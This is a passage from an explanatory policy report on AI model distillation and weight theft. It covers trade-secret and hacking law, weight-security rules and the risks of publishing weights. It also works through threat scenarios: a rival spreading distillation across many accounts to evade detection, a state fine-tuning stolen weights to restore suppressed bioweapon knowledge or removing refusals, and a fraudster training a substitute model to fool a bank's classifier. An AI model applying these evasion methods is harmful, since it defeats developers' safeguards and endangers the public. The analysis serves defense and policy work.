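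Trade-secret law is the closest fit, but it protects only information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. Sokhansanj's best argument for such a claim is that mass distillers use thousands of coordinated accounts to learn more than an ordinary customer could. A federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed over the mass scraping of insurance quotes, but that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Sokhansanj considers a successful claim over distillation very unlikely.

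Sokhansanj writes that the case would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning or token-level probabilities, but found no evidence that this was happening. The article appeared in July 2026, two months before OpenAI reported the extraction of reasoning it had encrypted. A claim over that material looks considerably stronger than one over ordinary answers, though no court has tested it. A claim over stolen weights is easier still, because the owner keeps them secret and the thief has to break in or betray a trust.

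The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is another option against distillers. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, violating it generally requires getting into an area that was closed to the user, not just breaking a website's terms. A distiller who returns under a false identity after a ban may have done that. Sokhansanj cites the convictions, upheld on appeal, of people who used others' credentials to log in to a public state website.

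On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). According to CNAS, the bill would direct the government to identify, punish and deter distillation by "entities of concern". It was still a proposal in July, according to Sokhansanj. In a November post, OpenAI still called for a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign copiers, which suggests that Congress had not passed one.

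Supporters and sceptics of such laws agree that companies need the government's help. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a think tank that favors intervention, calls the companies' own defenses necessary but insufficient. Sokhansanj also wants the government to help, by letting companies share information without breaking antitrust law and by tracing fraudulent accounts. They disagree about rights over the outputs. Sokhansanj fears that these rights would protect the largest developers from legitimate competition, and would first like a government study of how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities. Doing the study first seems reasonable, because people outside the Chinese laboratories know so little about the size of the effect.

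IAPS also sees export controls on chips as a limit on distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. Having fewer chips would limit that computing power, but it would restrict a laboratory's own research just as much, so export controls are a control on building models of any kind.

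### Duties to protect the weights

Laws on weight security, by contrast, place duties on the owner. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that companies may sign to show that they comply. Signatories set a security goal naming the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The duty lasts until the company publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. It doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters are already public.

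California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The company chooses the level of protection, so it could satisfy this part of the law by making a weak promise and keeping it. Neither the code's security duty nor SB 53's would have stopped the distillation campaigns of 2026.

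In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) among the steps that followed. It doesn't specify which kinds of attacker these measures should stop, so an outsider can't match them to one of RAND's levels.

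### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the access listed in all four rows of the table. The owner can't undo this, because removing the download page doesn't remove the copies people have already saved and passed on, and nobody keeps a list of who has them.

The interface controls work only when the owner runs the model. OpenAI could shut down the July operation and repair the flaw because every request passed through its servers. If someone finds a new way around a published model's safeguards, the developer can release a safer version, but users can keep the old one. They can also fine-tune away refusals or run the model without any filter.

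The remaining precautions all come before release. Filtering the training data leaves less for an attacker to recover. A developer can also fine-tune the model for harmful uses, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and use the result to decide whether to release it. This test shows only what today's methods can bring out of the model, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

Publishing a model's weights also has large benefits. Most of the experiments on distillation, unlearning and transfer described here depended on open-weight models, because outsiders could train them and read their activations. Users of an open model can keep their data on their own machines, and no company can take the model away from them. If equally capable models are already public, releasing another adds little risk, which is presumably why the EU code exempts weaker models from its security duty.

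Published weights can't be withdrawn, so a developer that is unsure about releasing them can sell access to the model first. It can then publish the weights a year later, when it has seen how people misuse the model and whether others have caught up.

### A rival who wants a cheap coding assistant

Suppose a company wants a coding assistant good enough to undercut a leading one. It can download an open-weight model that already writes code and train it on a million of the leader's answers, averaging 2,000 tokens each. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the data would cost $30,000. If the company stole the weights instead, the people involved would risk prison, and the model might cost too much to run for the company to offer it at a low price.

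Hiding the reasoning may not help the leader much here. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found that removing the reasoning from a teacher's answers cut a student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its ability to write code. A working program contains most of what the student needs to learn, and a paying customer has to receive the program.

The rival's remaining obstacle is the number of accounts it needs. At Anthropic's average of 670 exchanges per account, a million answers would take about 1,500 accounts. If the leader's checks stopped 90% of the rival's requests, the rival would need about 15,000 accounts, and at 99% about 150,000. Even then, the requests would cost at most $3 million if blocked ones were charged in full, so the difficulty is creating the accounts without being detected. These checks, helped by approval rules for resellers, can make copying slower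 and more obvious, but they can't prevent it. A small company that needed only 50,000 answers in one programming language might never be noticed.

### A state that wants a suppressed ability

Suppose a government wants help designing a biological weapon from a model whose developer suppressed that knowledge after training. Distilling the model would yield mostly refusals to the relevant questions. The weights would be much more useful, since a short fine-tuning run may restore the ability. A checkpoint from before the suppression would be even more useful because it wouldn't need that fine-tuning, so old checkpoints need at least as much protection as the released model.

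The attacker may have months, bribed employees and undisclosed software flaws, and RAND's highest security level is meant to stop that kind of operation. A developer who can't reach that level should assume that a determined state might eventually get the weights file, and should make the file less useful by filtering the knowledge the attacker wants out of the training data. Limits on queries matter here only if the attacker instead tries to get past the model's refusals.

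Cybersecurity is harder to handle this way, because customers use the same dangerous skill for defense. In OpenAI's experiment, the teacher model did programming and defensive work, and its students still improved at exploiting known flaws. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. A state may be able to get much of what it wants from such an ability through ordinary accounts. The developer then needs both the account checks used against a rival and the weight security used against a state.

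### A fraudster who wants to fool a classifier

A fraudster who wants a bank's image classifier to accept altered identity documents needs input gradients from a model that resembles the bank's near a particular image. If the bank added one new layer to a public model and left the rest unchanged, anyone can download most of the classifier. Otherwise, the fraudster has to train a substitute on the classifier's decisions.

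Returning only "accepted" or "rejected" won't prevent this, because the substitute attack by Chistyakova and Pautov needed only labels. But it used about 490 queries per image. If the bank locked an account after five rejected documents, that many rejections would take 98 accounts, each with its own fake identity. A patient fraudster might need fewer accounts, since most of those queries went into finding smaller changes after the first success. But a bank can set a much tighter limit than a chatbot company can, because hardly any honest customer submits an identity document a hundred times.

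Weight security matters if the classifier runs on the bank's servers. If the bank puts it in a phone app so that it can work offline, every customer has the file, and the fraudster can compute the gradients directly and test every attempt in private. The bank should then treat the app's result as advisory and check the document's number against the issuer's records, which can't be changed by editing the image.
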